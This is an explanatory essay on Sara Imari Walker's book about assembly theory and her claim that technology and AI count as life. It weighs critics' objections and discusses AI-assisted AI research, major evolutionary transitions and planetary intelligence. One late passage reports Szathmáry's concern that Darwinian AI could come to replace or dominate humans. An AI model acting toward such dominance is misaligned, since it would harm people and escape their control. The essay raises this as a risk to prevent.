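# Technology and artificial intelligence in Sara Imari Walker's "Life as No One Knows It"

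## What is the book, and how well does its theory of life stand up?

*Life as No One Knows It: The Physics of Life's Emergence* is a popular science book by Sara Imari Walker, a theoretical physicist and astrobiologist who studies how life begins and where else in the universe it might exist. Riverhead Books published it on August 6, 2024. Walker argues that existing science doesn't adequately explain what life is, and proposes assembly theory, a theory for identifying life by the complexity of the things it produces. She includes technology and artificial intelligence among those things, as well as organisms.

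Walker is a professor at Arizona State University and, according to her publisher, Penguin Random House, deputy director of its Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science. She developed assembly theory with Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow. The New York Times (2024) dates her involvement to a 2015 conference in Washington, where Cronin described a way of comparing molecules by the number of steps it takes to form them.

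The book opens with other scientists' views of life, among them a colleague's proposal that life does not exist. In the first third, Walker also introduces information, selection and causation, and concludes that the current laws of physics cannot explain life. Big Think's *A bold challenge to the orthodox definition of life* describes a page in this part with a single line asking the reader to turn it. When the reader does, information that began in Walker's mind has moved a piece of paper. The longest chapter, on assembly theory, fills the middle third, according to American Scientist's *Some Assembly Required* (2024), a review by a fellow astrobiologist. The rest of the book applies the theory to the search for alien life, the origin of life and the future of life on Earth, and the second-to-last chapter proposes a machine for creating life in the laboratory. The pages on Earth's future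 are the closest to technology and AI.

Walker sets out the case about technology at length in *AI Is Life*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in 2023. The essay and the book are separate texts, but they overlap in wording as well as argument. In the essay, Walker describes individuals as "temporary instances of bundles of informational lineages"; in the book, she describes each person as "just one temporary instance of life on this planet."

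### Why definitions of life fail

Walker begins by arguing that every existing definition of life includes something it shouldn't or excludes something it should include. Defining living things as those that reproduce or sustain themselves excludes viruses and parasites, which depend on a host, while defining them as those that consume energy includes fire. Astrobiologists often use a definition developed by a NASA working group, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution." Walker objects in the essay that no individual animal meets this definition, because only populations evolve, and that it assumes life must be chemical. Publishers Weekly's *Life as No One Knows It* (2024) reports that she makes a similar point in the book with worker bees, which can't reproduce and so wouldn't count as alive under the NASA definition.

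These counterexamples rely on ordinary judgment. A definition that admits fire looks wrong because everyone already agrees that fire isn't alive. But Walker wants a theory of life, not a definition that fits ordinary judgment better. Physicists, similarly, have a theory of gravity and don't argue about how to define it. A good theory can overrule common sense, as it would have to for satellites to count as life, but only if it explains and predicts things. Much of her case therefore depends on how well assembly theory does this.

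### The assembly index and the assembly equation

The assembly index of an object is the fewest joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when the builder may reuse anything already built. The basic parts are chemical bonds for a molecule or, in a simpler example, letters for a word.

The word ABRACADABRA has an index of 7. Joining A to B, then adding R and A, makes ABRA in three joins. Adding C, A and D one at a time makes ABRACAD after six. The seventh join attaches a second ABRA, which needs no extra joins to build because ABRA already exists. Without reuse, the eleven letters would take ten joins. A row of eleven As needs only five joins (making rows of two, four, eight, ten and then eleven), while eleven different letters need all ten.

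As the last comparison shows, a string with no pattern scores higher than a real word, so a high index can't by itself be a sign of life or of anything else interesting. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023), the Nature paper that brought the theory to wide notice, deals with this by adding a second quantity, the copy number, which is how many identical copies of the object are found. Chance might produce one very complicated molecule, but it is very unlikely to produce the same one twice, because the number of possible molecules grows faster than exponentially with each joining step. If many copies exist, something must be steering the process toward them. Walker and her colleagues call this selection, a term they use for any process, including Darwin's natural selection, by which some possible objects come to exist or persist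 rather than others.

Sharma and colleagues combine the two quantities in what they call the assembly equation:

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}\left(\frac{n_i-1}{N_T}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the "assembly" of a collection of objects, intended to measure the total amount of selection it took to produce them. $N$ is the number of different kinds of object in the collection, and $N_T$ is the total number of objects, counting all copies. For each kind $i$, $a_i$ is its assembly index and $n_i$ is its copy number. $e$ is Euler's number, about 2.718.

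Suppose a collection holds ten objects, and five of them are copies of something with index 7. Those copies contribute $e^7 \times (5-1)/10$, or about 439. An object with only one copy contributes nothing, however complex it is, because $n_i - 1$ is zero. The contribution grows exponentially with the index but only linearly with the number of copies, so two copies of an object with index 15, also in a collection of ten, would contribute about 327,000.

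Because the equation divides by $N_T$, it barely reflects how abundant an object is in absolute terms, even though "high abundance" is half of the theory's criterion for life. If a sample contains only copies of one object, ten copies give $0.9\,e^{a}$ and a million give almost exactly $e^{a}$. The formula is also still changing. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) replaces $n_i-1$ with $n_i$, sums only over objects that have more than one copy, and multiplies the result by a further factor. It also justifies the exponential differently. Sharma and colleagues derived it from a pool of parts that grows steadily as building proceeds, whereas the newer paper derives it from the assumption that selection turns a continuum of possibilities into separate objects. It would be premature to treat $A$ as an established physical quantity like mass or temperature, though the theory's best-known experiment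 doesn't depend on it.

### The threshold of fifteen

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, reported that experiment in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021). They wanted to know whether there is an index above which only life makes molecules in detectable amounts.

The team began by simulating 3 million branching trees, with each branch representing a way of adding bonds to a growing molecule. They made some joins up to ten thousand times more likely than others, as real reactions are. In this model, a molecule with an index between 15 and 20 had roughly a one in $10^{23}$ chance of forming without guidance. That is about one molecule in a mole (18 grams, for water), far too little for any instrument to detect.

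Then came the measurements. A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart and records the fragments as peaks. Molecules with a high index have more distinct parts, so they should give more peaks, and for over a hundred known molecules the number of peaks did track the calculated index, with a correlation of 0.89. The team could therefore estimate the index of unknown molecules by counting peaks. They ran the method on:

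- biological material, including *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, urine peptides, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scottish whisky and the complex natural product Taxol;
- mixtures made without biology, including the products of a Miller–Urey experiment, which sends sparks through gases to imitate the early Earth;
- minerals such as quartz and granite;
- coal and burned yeast;
- samples whose origin the analysts didn't know, among them a piece of the Murchison meteorite and sediment about 14 million years old.

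Only material from living things gave readings above about 15, but bay sediment and some of the whisky gave lower readings despite their biological origins. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a sample didn't come from living things.

This is a good result, but it is easy to overstate. The model gave only a range for the threshold, and the figure of about 15 came from this particular set of samples. The non-living mixtures in the set cover a small part of what chemistry can do without life. The test also concerns where a molecule came from, not whether it is alive. Publishers Weekly summarizes Walker as holding that things requiring 15 or more steps "should be considered living," but Taxol meets that threshold and is not alive. Nor can the instrument distinguish a molecule made by a cell from one made by a chemist, which is why Marshall and colleagues write that high-index molecules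 come from "living (or technological) processes."

The threshold of 15 also applies only to molecules, so it can't be used to work out what a phone or a language model would have to score. Sharma and colleagues expect the theory to extend to computer programs, languages and much else, but add that each extension will need its own account of what the building steps are and how they could physically happen.

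### Is the index just compression?

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, leads the theory's most persistent critics. Their main criticism is that the assembly index is a familiar idea from computer science under a new name. A ZIP file, for example, saves space by storing a repeated passage once and pointing back to it, which looks a lot like building ABRA once and using it twice.

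The group has made the charge in several forms. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) places the theory inside algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. (LZ, or Lempel–Ziv, is the family of compression methods behind ZIP.) *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) identifies it with Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a message is. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues address the life-detection method in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024). In *King's researchers refute the validity of “Assembly Theory of Everything” hypothesis* (2024), a summary from King's College London, Zenil reports that ordinary compression algorithms gave the same results as the assembly index when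 applied to the molecular data, and that the original team never tried them.

The assembly index is designed to discount repetition, so a second copy of a gene adds only one join. For this reason, one of the objections in that summary fails. Jesper Tegnér, a co-author, says that assembly theory would make onions and ferns more alive than humans, because some of them have far longer genomes with many copies of their genes.

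Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, with Walker and Cronin among them, replied at length. They give pairs of strings for which the assembly index and a standard compression measure disagree about whether the two are equally complex, which is enough to show that these are different quantities. They also prove that finding the assembly index of a string is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, while the usual compression algorithms run fast. (Strictly, this second argument assumes that no fast method exists, which most computer scientists believe and no one has proved. The pairs of strings don't need the assumption.)

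Their more interesting argument is about chemistry. Imagine a chain molecule whose units spell out the first hundred digits of $e$. A very short program prints those digits, so the molecule is simple by the shortest-program measure. But before life began there were no computers to run the program. The chain would have to form unit by unit, like any random chain of the same length, and its assembly index is correspondingly high. If the question is how likely a molecule is to form on a lifeless planet, the index seems to measure the right thing.

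Still, the critics were partly right. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) shows that, for strings, the assembly index equals the size of the smallest "grammar" that generates the string, where a grammar is a set of rules that each join two pieces. Computer scientists already study that quantity in work on data compression. So the index of a string is not mathematically new, although it differs from Shannon entropy and from what a ZIP program computes. Kempes and colleagues come close to conceding this when they put the index in the same class as other *optimal* compression methods.

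The two sides still flatly disagree about the practical charge. Zenil's group reports that off-the-shelf compression sorts the samples just as well. Kempes and colleagues answer that no computational measure has been shown to match the index as a physical measurement, and that the index "should be expected" to make fewer mistakes, which is an expectation rather than a test result. Scoring a fresh set of blinded samples with both methods would do more to settle this than further theorems. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, takes a position between the camps that looks about right: the theory has merit, but it is less novel than its authors claim and doesn't supply a new explanation of biological evolution.

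### Minerals above the line

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) challenged the threshold more directly in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, which calculated the index for tightly bonded clusters of atoms inside minerals. They left out whole crystals because the theory covers only objects that come in separate, countable copies. The clusters they chose plausibly form in water or molten rock before the crystal does. Most of the common clusters scored 10 or less, but a cage of uranium and carbonate groups in the rare mineral ewingite scored 20, and a cluster of titanium, silicon and cerium in ilmajokite scored 21.

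Those figures come from the 2021 study's counting method, which treats the first bond as a step and doesn't always find the shortest route. Cronin's group also uses an exact method, which counts only the joins and gives both clusters a score of 18. But the threshold would probably drop too, to 13 or 14 by Hazen and colleagues' estimate, so both clusters would still exceed it.

Walker told The New York Times that the study was flawed. She said her team had designed its method for molecules, and minerals are lattices with some disorder in them, not free-floating clusters of atoms. Hazen and colleagues had tried to avoid this objection by their choice of clusters, but that works only if the clusters exist as free objects before the crystal forms. Their two best examples each have a different weakness. Chemists have made clusters similar to ewingite's in the laboratory, but the mineral forms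 in oxidized conditions, and on Earth the oxygen comes from photosynthesis, so life arguably contributed to it. Hazen and colleagues answer that a lifeless planet could become oxidized in other ways. Ilmajokite forms with no biological influence, but they inferred its cluster from the structure of the finished crystal. Walker would find it much harder to dismiss a single mineral with neither weakness.

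Hazen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Perhaps minerals follow different assembly rules from organic molecules, in which case the theory's proponents should state openly that it doesn't cover them. That would be awkward for a theory meant to apply to life of any chemistry, and Kempes and colleagues expect it to cover minerals in time. Or perhaps the boundary is higher than 15 and less sharp. The assembly index of minerals may not go much above 21, while life, and later technology, can keep producing objects with ever higher indices. The second explanation keeps the central idea but drops the exact threshold, and it seems to fit the evidence better. Hazen told the Times that he liked the core idea but was "not sure they should set a number."

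Cronin and Walker's side still defends the threshold of 15. Kempes and colleagues repeated in 2025 that experiments have found molecules above it only in living samples. This is compatible with the mineral results, which are calculations rather than laboratory measurements, but doesn't answer them. Work has since moved toward better instruments. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use machine learning to estimate the index from a molecule's spectrum without first knowing its structure, with planetary missions in mind. They note that careful calibration and standard instrument settings would make the predictions more reliable. A more accurate index is useful whoever is right about minerals, but it can't show that lifeless chemistry never gets past 15 unless someone also looks in the places where it might.

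### Reception

Reviewers in the general press mostly liked the book. American Scientist's reviewer, who had followed Walker's work for years, was most impressed by how many fields she draws together, from the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere to the philosophy of mind. Kirkus Reviews called it "Ingenious, but not for the faint of heart," and Publishers Weekly said it might be a "game changer." None of these reviewers assesses the published criticism of assembly theory.

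Zenil's review, *Book Review of “Life as no one knows it”*, consists almost entirely of that criticism. He complains that Walker spends much of the book promoting Cronin's theory, which he says several groups have "disproven," and that she leaves out the counter-evidence. Zenil is not a neutral reader, since he briefly worked with Walker and his group promotes a rival approach to the same questions. He describes the theory as reducing life's complexity to counting copies, which leaves out the counting of steps, the larger part of the theory. "Disproven" is also too strong, because the theory's originality and threshold are in doubt but its main experimental finding still stands. His complaint about omissions is fairer, since a reader new to the subject would want to know how contested the theory was by the time the book came out.

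The philosopher of science John Dupré has a different objection, which would still apply even if Walker were right on every technical dispute. In *Philosophical Dead Ends*, Dupré (2024) grants that many copies of a complex object point to a lineage, a chain of earlier objects able to build the later ones, but he doesn't think this tells us much about life. Even a perfect detector for the products of life would leave open what life is. Dupré finds that by the end of the book, the answer comes down to only the suggestion that information is somehow central, with no clear account of what "information" means.

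Technology hardly comes up in any of this. Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly don't mention it as part of Walker's argument. American Scientist retells her satellite example, in which planets form when matter clumps together, and Earth is the only planet known to throw matter back out on purpose, because people learned enough physics to build rockets. Big Think mentions AI once, in parentheses, as something through which information might act as a cause. Dupré comes closest to discussing technology when he writes that life, for Walker, is whatever explains the existence of large numbers of "mice or MacBooks," a view he finds "harmless enough."

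## Why does the book count technology and AI as life?

Dupré's pairing of mice with MacBooks is fair to Walker, who puts organisms and tools in one category because of how they come to exist. It doesn't matter to her argument what a tool does or how closely it resembles an animal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex objects don't turn up in many copies by chance, so where they do, selection must have produced them.
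2. Selection works along lineages, in which each object depends on earlier objects able to make it.
3. Every human tool depends on a lineage that runs through its makers and back to the origin of life.
4. "Life" means everything that only evolution and selection can produce.
5. So human tools are life, and AI systems are too.

The first three lines are claims about the world, and most people wouldn't need assembly theory to accept that they are true of a screwdriver. The fourth is a definition, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

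In a sentence from the book collected in Goodreads' *Life as No One Knows It Quotes*, Walker writes that a complex object can exist in many copies only if its makers, and their makers, also exist in many copies, forming "a chain of objects that can cause others to come into existence." She concludes that "the first life never died" in a passage from the book that she reads to Bailey in the podcast interview *Sara Imari Walker on Making Sense of Life, the Universe, and Ourselves*. She says that it branched, and she counts trees, minerals, her coffee cup and the keyboard she is typing on among its branches.

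### Screwdrivers, satellites and ravens

Walker uses a screwdriver to explain function, which she defines as a relationship between objects that arises through selection. A screwdriver needs steel, which needs mines and furnaces, which need earlier tools and people to think of them. It also needs screws, or there would be no reason to make one. Nothing in the steel alone makes it a tool for turning screws. Walker adds that nobody could list all the possible uses of a screwdriver, because nobody knows every object it might be used on.

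The satellite example shows why the number of copies matters. A meteor strike can throw rock off a planet once, by accident. Walker contrasts this with launching satellites, which she calls "anti-accretion" and describes, in a passage quoted by American Scientist, as "repeatable in a programmable sense." If launches can happen every day, something that makes them happen must persist on the planet. In the essay, Walker identifies it as knowledge. Satellites needed Newton's law of gravitation, and Newton needed geometry and clocks to formulate it.

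Repetition alone isn't enough, though. Saturn's moon Enceladus continuously sprays ice into space, apparently through ordinary geology. A satellite differs because it is also far too complicated to form without a maker.

The essay applies the same reasoning to AI. Ravens wouldn't exist without dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers, and ChatGPT wouldn't exist if humans hadn't diverged from other apes and developed language. The two histories differ, since ravens hatch from the eggs of other ravens, while ChatGPT came from engineers, chips and an enormous amount of text. Walker's idea of a lineage covers both because it requires only that each member depend on earlier ones.

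To count as life, an object has to be complex as well as depend on a lineage. A bomb crater depends on a bomb, which depends on people, and so on back to the first cells. But a meteor can make much the same crater, so the crater isn't something that *only* evolution and selection can produce, and it doesn't count as life.

### Technology in the broad sense

Walker broadens "technology" as much as "life." In the essay, she defines it as the use of knowledge to make possible what otherwise wouldn't be, and describes knowledge as "information selected over time." Nobody has to know this information in the ordinary sense, so wings qualify, as do photosystems I and II, the protein complexes that let plants and some bacteria harvest light. The photosystems helped fill the atmosphere with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago. Translation, which cells use to read DNA and make proteins, is by her account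 one of the oldest technologies, at roughly 3.8 billion years old. Microscopes and telescopes extend a line of inventions that began with light-sensitive cells and continued with eyes.

An obvious objection is that engineers choose their designs, whereas ravens' wings evolved without anyone choosing them. Walker grants that human selection is more efficient and more directed, but suggests that the underlying physics "may be no different" in any other respect. She seems to dismiss the difference too quickly, because an engineer can reject a bridge design before anyone builds it, while natural selection can only weed out organisms that already exist. Walker herself writes that people have to imagine a possibility before they can cause it to exist. She can answer that the ability to imagine things also evolved, but its origin doesn't settle how it works.

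A telescope meets Walker's definition of life if it could exist only after evolution had produced somebody to build it, no matter how that person designed it. Her argument therefore doesn't require design and natural selection to be the same process.

### "Life" and "alive"

The essay distinguishes "life" from "alive", which most people use interchangeably. "Life" covers objects that only evolution and selection can produce, while something is "alive" when it is actively carrying out evolution and selection. A dead cat is life, because nothing else produces cats, but it isn't alive.

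A screwdriver belongs with the dead cat. So does a large language model stored on a disk, which is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody loads it. (Unlike the cat, it can start again.)

It is harder to say whether a running model is alive. Walker told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that an individual organism does evolve in assembly theory's sense, because "you're constructing yourself all the time." A cat, for example, replaces its own cells, but a language model normally does nothing similar while answering questions, since its parameters stay as training left them. In the same interview, Walker calls a trained model a "crystal" of the language of its time, though a highly dynamic one. Picking each word from many candidates might count as selection in Walker's broad sense, but if that were enough to make a model alive, a coin-sorting machine would probably be alive too.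 Training fits Walker's account better than ordinary use does, because it repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors.

Walker doesn't always keep to the distinction when she speaks. She told Bailey that the deeper a chain of objects gets, "the more alive we think it is." By that measure a dead cat is as alive as a living one, since both have the same evolutionary history. With Fridman, she called language alive, then changed this to "Life maybe," and said she didn't know exactly where she stood. The essay's version is clearer and gives more sensible answers.

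### AI that helps to build AI

An AI model may help to produce the next model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators at METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyze the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

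Walker's definition seems to imply that such a model is closer to "alive" than a stored file is, because it actively helps to produce the next member of its own lineage. Walker doesn't draw this inference herself, and it needs some care because tools have always helped to make tools. Katherine Hayles, a theorist of technology who discusses Walker's claim in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, notes that anthropologists define a tool as an artifact used to make another artifact. A sharpened stone helps to make an axe, and the axe helps to make a canoe.

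However, people choose which stone axes to keep. AI would be closer to "alive" if it did some of the selecting itself, by proposing changes to the next model, testing them and choosing which ones survive. METR's figures measure the pace of improvement, so they don't show how much of this work AI does. While people set the goals and supply the computers, it makes more sense to call the company and its models together "alive" than the models alone. Walker would probably agree, since she told Fridman that technology is creative "with us, obviously. Not independently of us."

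### Life, or only a product of life?

Hayles is sympathetic to Walker but sees "large leaps" that need careful argument. In her summary, Walker claims that AI is life because it emerged from life. As stated, that inference fails, because smoke emerges from fire but isn't fire.

Walker sometimes makes a more modest claim. In *The Physics of Causation*, she and Cronin predict that any object above their complexity threshold is "either alive or the product of life." She told Bailey that an iPhone is "definitely a biosignature," meaning a sign of life, and described technology as "artifacts that life creates." Something life creates need not itself be alive, so these statements are much easier to defend than "AI is life." They are also all that a measurement of complexity could support.

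Her best reply is that the objection treats individual organisms as the real living things and everything they make as a by-product. For Walker, the lineage is what lasts, and a raven, like a cup, is a temporary product of earlier life. There is some support for this view in biology. A snail secretes its shell and a raven's feathers are dead tissue, yet few people would describe either animal without them.

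This works well against anyone who thinks there is a sharp line between organisms and their products, but it doesn't remove the difference between ravens and cups. A fertile raven egg carries what it needs to develop into another raven, given warmth, while a cup can contribute to the making of other cups only as a model for a potter. Walker can express this difference by saying that ravens are alive and cups aren't. But then what she means by "alive" is close to what most people mean by "life," and the objection still holds in her own vocabulary, where calling AI "life" gives it the same status as a coffee cup.

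### Pencils and people

The essay lists pencils among the objects of life. Does a category that holds both pencils and people still explain anything?

Walker answers with the history of physics. To describe motion, physicists ignore an object's color, texture and age and keep only a few quantities, such as its mass, position and velocity. Before Newton, it would have seemed absurd to put the moon and a falling apple in one category. Walker thinks a theory of life will also have to ignore many familiar details.

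It's a good reply, but Newton had a successful prediction to justify his broad category. The moon is about 60 times as far from the center of the Earth as the apple, so gravity should be about 3,600 times weaker there, and the moon's orbit curves by the amount this predicts. Assembly theory has no comparable result for technology. Nobody appears to have published an assembly index for a working piece of software or an AI model. Molecules remain the most commonly studied case, according to *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025).

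Software might seem like an easy next step because a program is a string of symbols. *Templated Assembly Theory* (2026) gives the standard rule for strings, which lets two pieces join if the result occurs somewhere in the finished string. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) cites earlier work on binary messages. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) offers fast ways to approximate the assembly index, and Walker's group released free software with the paper.

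But it isn't clear what a score for an AI model would mean. The basic parts could be bits or whole instructions, and the choice would change the score. A worse problem is that a model's numbers are mostly random before training, and random strings score high. An untrained model would therefore probably score about as high as a trained one of the same size, although only the trained one can hold a conversation.

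It would also be necessary to know what score rules out chance. Cronin and Walker offer a general formula in *The Physics of Causation* for the highest index that an object can have and still turn up in detectable numbers without selection:

$$a_M=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(N_T/M)}{\ln(1+b)}\right\rfloor-1$$

$N_T$ is again the total number of objects, and $M$ is the number of identical copies an instrument needs to detect them. The branching factor, $b$, reflects how many other things could form at each step. The half-brackets mean rounding down. If material spreads evenly over all the possibilities, each step divides the expected number of copies of any one object by $1+b$, so a long sequence of steps soon leaves too few copies to detect.

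For $10^{23}$ objects and an instrument that needs a million copies, the threshold is 16 if $b$ is 9 and 55 if $b$ is 1. The value of $b$ varies with the material, and there seems to be no estimate of it for phones or programs. Cronin and Walker also leave out that lifeless processes favor some paths over others, because including this would require assumptions about the environment. A lifeless process that favored some paths strongly enough could get past the threshold. They could call this selection, since they accept that selection happens outside biology, but then selection alone wouldn't establish life.

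Pencils do have makers, but assembly theory hasn't yet led to any new knowledge about pencils, which the comparison with Newton would require.

### Arguments from function

Other writers argue that AI is life because of what it does. In *A New Form Of Life*, Haseltine (2026), a former Harvard Medical School professor, defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy, and says AI systems already have all four. A pencil doesn't meet this definition. Haseltine rejects the objection that AI can't be alive because it depends on data centers, arguing that a virus depends on cells in the same way.

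The comparison between viruses and language models is weakest on reproduction. Inside a cell, a virus's genome directs the machinery that copies it, whereas engineers ordinarily start the copying of a language model's file. Walker avoids this difficulty because her argument doesn't require AI to reproduce.

She would also reject Haseltine's description of AI as a "second form of life" and an inevitable result of the laws of nature. For Walker, AI belongs to the one lineage that has always existed on Earth, and she told Fridman that she dislikes thinking of technologies as a separate species. She doesn't think particular technologies are inevitable either. She told Bailey that even the microphones in front of her probably exist nowhere else in the universe.

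In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded an AI research group at Google, defines life as "a self-modifying computational state of matter" that can grow, heal and copy itself heritably. Following the mathematician John von Neumann, he argues that anything that builds a copy of itself by following internal instructions is literally a computer. His team also ran an experiment in which thousands of random strings of code interacted until functional code emerged. He says this happened because code that propagates itself tends to persist.

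In his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas also explains life through selection. He writes that life arises through selection for the ability to persist by actively constructing itself, so a screwdriver is not life. He says he didn't design his definitions to settle cases such as chatbots, but he holds that large AI models are intelligent, that intelligence needs life, and that neither exists in isolation. Together, these claims suggest that AI is part of a living network, which is close to Walker's view that technology is creative only together with people.

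They disagree about computation. Walker told Fridman about an example from the mathematician John Conway, in which someone programs a string of lights in a barn so that it can carry out any computation. She thinks the computing comes from the programmer's theory, not the lights. Her argument is persuasive for the lights but less so for cells, which were reading and copying their own instructions billions of years before anyone had a theory of computation.

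Whether life is defined by descent or by function affects what new evidence could show. If an AI system began to copy and maintain itself without human help, Haseltine and Agüera y Arcas would have a stronger case for calling it life. Walker's case would stay the same, because ChatGPT already met her definition of life when it was released. For her, the new ability would matter only to whether the system was alive.

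## What does it mean for a biosphere to become a technosphere?

If every tool belongs to the lineage that began with the first cells, so does the planet-wide system that people and their tools now form. Walker thinks this system is a new stage in the evolution of life. In a passage that Walter Cummins quotes in a review, she writes that the emergence of AI and planetary-scale computation "can be seen as an evolutionary progression—a biosphere becoming a technosphere." She then asks when a biosphere will have enough technology to solve its own origins, and how that will change its later evolution.

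A biosphere is all of a planet's living things, taken as one system. "Technosphere" is a newer term from Peter Haff, whose work Szerszynski (2016) discusses in *Viewing the technosphere in an interplanetary light*. Haff uses it for large technological systems such as energy, transport and agriculture, together with the people and institutions that run them. In this usage, Earth has both a biosphere and a technosphere. Walker told Fridman that by "technosphere" she means "the global integration of life and technology on this planet." Her technosphere includes the biosphere, so she can describe a biosphere as becoming a technosphere.

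### Major transitions

In the essay, Walker describes the progression as a series of growing scales: molecules, cells, multicellular bodies, societies, "multisocietal" groups such as international companies, and finally the planet. She doesn't think the steps are inevitable, although multicellular bodies have evolved independently at least 25 times. In her view, "thinking" technologies may be the next step because they let a global society process more information than individual brains can handle.

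Walker is building on the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who proposed eight "major transitions" in 1995. As Szerszynski lists them, these were the changes from:

- free replicating molecules to molecules in compartments;
- separate replicators to chromosomes;
- RNA to DNA and proteins;
- simple cells to complex cells;
- asexual clones to sexual populations;
- single-celled organisms to animals, plants and fungi;
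- solitary animals to colonies in which some members don't reproduce;
- primate societies to human societies with language.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry mainly had in mind changes in how living things store and transmit information, which don't always produce larger organisms. DNA, for instance, took over the storage of genetic information from RNA without joining organisms into anything larger. The two biologists also noticed that after many transitions, things that once replicated independently could do so only as parts of a larger unit. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside cells.

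Critics complained that the list lacked unity. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, biologists have since moved toward the stricter criterion that a major transition must produce a new population of evolutionary individuals. Language doesn't meet it because it didn't merge free-living people into a larger individual.

AI could reasonably count as a transition under the 1995 definition, which Walker relies on. A language model stores patterns from an enormous amount of text in a form that engineers can copy exactly, and it can generate new text from them. But writing and printing also changed how people store information, and neither is on the list of transitions. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* suggests that a true transition might be one that changes the basis of inheritance, and through that what can evolve afterward. For example,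 chromosomes made linked genes replicate together, which let organisms develop networks of genes that separate replicators couldn't. It is too early to say whether AI will have a similar effect.

Under the stricter criterion, AI doesn't qualify today. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes current systems as having "persistence without descent". Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, but the systems don't reproduce independently, and neither does any combination of a person and an AI. Rainey thinks such systems could still change the conditions under which humans evolve, without creating a new individual. A new individual could arise if AI systems formed replicating lineages and entered partnerships with people, or if parents passed AI on to their children while raising them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality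 between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey suggested that this inheritance might work by copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. If some human–AI pairs then left more descendants than others, selection could act on the pair.

Walker's planetary AI looks most like the case in which no new individual forms. Szerszynski also points out that the technosphere only partly follows the earlier pattern. People find it increasingly hard to live outside the technosphere, much as mitochondria can't live outside cells. But the bacteria that became mitochondria lost their independence, whereas machines never had any and would gain the ability to reproduce if they learned to copy themselves. Mutual dependence isn't enough for a major transition either. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) note in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that not every cooperative group is on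 its way to one.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry says that "we may witness a new 'major transition'" if people fail to act. He sees this as a future in which AI replaces or dominates humans, and he wants to prevent it. That gives little support to Walker's picture, in which people and machines are already joining into a larger living system.

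Even the more cautious claim has critics. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Szathmáry and his co-authors overstate how close this kind of evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle, which is a reason to prepare for a transition but not evidence that one is near. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) makes the more basic point that although AI systems are growing in scale and complexity, and teams of AI agents blur what a "single" AI is, similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

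Walker writes that the transition would be hard to recognize because planetary life is ahead of us in evolutionary time and much larger than we are. This could be true, but it would also excuse a lack of evidence. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* raises the same difficulty about proposals that human societies are becoming organisms, because guesses about what the larger entity will look like are hard to assess if it doesn't exist yet or is only beginning to form.

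### Planetary intelligence

Walker had already worked out a more detailed account with two other astrobiologists. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that a planet's inhabitants acquire and apply on a planetary scale, and that becomes part of how the planet's systems function. They describe four stages:

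| Stage | On Earth | Relation to the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Before about 2.5 billion years ago | Life has only weak effects on air, water and rock |
| Mature biosphere | After that | Life strongly shapes all three, and some of the feedbacks may keep conditions stable |
| Immature technosphere | Today | Technology changes the planet without regard to the effects on civilization |
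| Mature technosphere | Not yet reached | Civilization deliberately keeps its effects within safe limits |

A planet with full planetary intelligence would have five properties. Its intelligence would be emergent, belonging to the whole and not to any part. Information would flow through networks, and it would mean something to the system. Oxygen levels can rise and fall on a lifeless planet, but nothing can respond to them as a signal unless there is life. The planet would also be a complex adaptive system, in which the parts produce overall patterns that influence the parts. Lastly, it would be autopoietic, meaning it would continually produce and maintain itself.

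Earth today falls short on self-maintenance, because industry is damaging the conditions it depends on. Frank and colleagues, including Walker, therefore rank an immature technosphere like Earth's below a mature biosphere in planetary intelligence. Edwards similarly notes in *Space, Time, Mass* that the technosphere, unlike the biosphere, mostly doesn't recycle its wastes.
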